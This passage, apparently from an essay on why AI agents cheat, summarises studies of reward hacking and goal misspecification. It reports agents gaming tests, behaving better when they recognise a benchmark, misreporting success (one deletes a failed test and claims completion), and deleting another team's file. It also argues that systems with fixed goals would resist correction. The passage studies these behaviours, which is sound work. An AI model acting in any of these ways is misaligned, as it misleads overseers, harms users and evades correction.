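| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.2% or as high as 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, and it shows that giving a capable model a task doesn't inevitably lead to heavy cheating.

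The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. On a different benchmark, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the settings where Fable 5.2 cheated, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only lowered the previous version's rate from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work and peralice calls it tentative, but it is a reason to be careful with low scores on any test that a model might recognise.

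Agents misbehave in ordinary use too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misreporting success and of evading oversight, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had finished converting the set. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

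Such cases cast doubt on the fourth condition, because people often check an agent's report of its work instead of the work itself. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the collection effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had been doing it.

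### What the cheating is evidence of

This behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a task goal that is checked against something in the world, as when it is trying to win a game and the record of the game is a file it can edit. It may have a goal about its score, or it may have misunderstood what the user wanted.

Misunderstanding explains much of agents' bad behavior. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. It did free up the space, so it hadn't fooled a scorer. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user complaints, and an automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody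 has verified the complaints, and users may find an overeager agent easier to spot than one that has gamed a test.

If models cheat because they misunderstand the task, clearer instructions should help. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though the threat of failure may explain part of this large drop. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter instructions.

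Confusion does not easily explain the remaining cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all five of the frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, though it had not prompted any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them, and another that recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. When the researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

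A goal about the score doesn't fully explain cheating either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", as a score-seeker would. But most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which is a poor way to get a high score, so some of the behaviour looks like plain imitation. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where the rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

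Researchers could distinguish the first two readings by letting an agent edit the file that stores a chess game while telling it, truthfully, that an independent observer will decide who won. An agent whose goal is for the file to show a win would still edit it. An agent whose goal is the observer's approval would leave the file alone or look for a way to influence the observer.

Under any of these readings, the agents didn't meet the conditions for confinement, because they knew about computers and tests and could reach things that their tasks didn't require. So the cheating rates are strong evidence that giving a general-purpose agent a narrow job doesn't confine it, but they aren't evidence against the drug search. Moving the checker out of the agent's reach would help if the goal is about a record, and somewhat if it is about a score, but it wouldn't have protected the other team's file.

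### When a goal about the world is slightly wrong

If today's agents cheat because they care too little about what users want, giving them a goal about the world might help, but only if the goal is right or the agents let people correct it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained system's goal will always be slightly off. Developers can't express exactly what they mean, and training on finite data with finite computing power doesn't produce exactly what they express. A small error may be harmless until a system optimises hard enough, and they argue that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much.

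For example, the warehouse owner might give a system the goal of making the real stock as dry as possible. Let *x* be how much moisture the system removes. The owner's benefit is *x* − *x*²/20, because books that get too dry begin to crack.

| Moisture removed, which is what the system values | Benefit to the owner |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 30 | −15 |

If the system's equipment can only reach 5, every improvement it makes benefits the owner, who sees months of excellent results and no warning. A better system reaches 30 and ruins the stock. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. They show that nobody can rule out a breaking point, which is weaker than showing that every system has one within reach.

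A task goal could contain the same mistake. The simulation would recommend removing 30 units, and the manager could see this and ask why. The manager could then change the formula and run the search again, and the optimiser would have no way to prevent this. The system with the goal about the real stock can predict that a correction would cut the moisture it removes from 30 units to 10. That outcome is worse by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the correction.

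Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that people can typically change a bad objective. But they argue that a fixed goal about consequences tends to produce catastrophe once a system is capable enough and works in a complex environment. It matters that the goal is fixed, because a system that was unsure of its goal, and treated corrections as information about it, would have less reason to resist them.

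Outside a confined model, goals about a score can be just as dangerous as goals about the world. Cohen's agent would resist people as strongly as the book-drying system, and it wouldn't keep the books dry. The system with the slightly wrong goal would detect the wet cartons under the plastic. Its designers could also limit the damage by asking for stock that is dry enough, with a target of 10 units. But if they asked it to make as sure as possible that the stock had reached the target, it would be in the same position as the theorem prover, because it could always open another carton to check.
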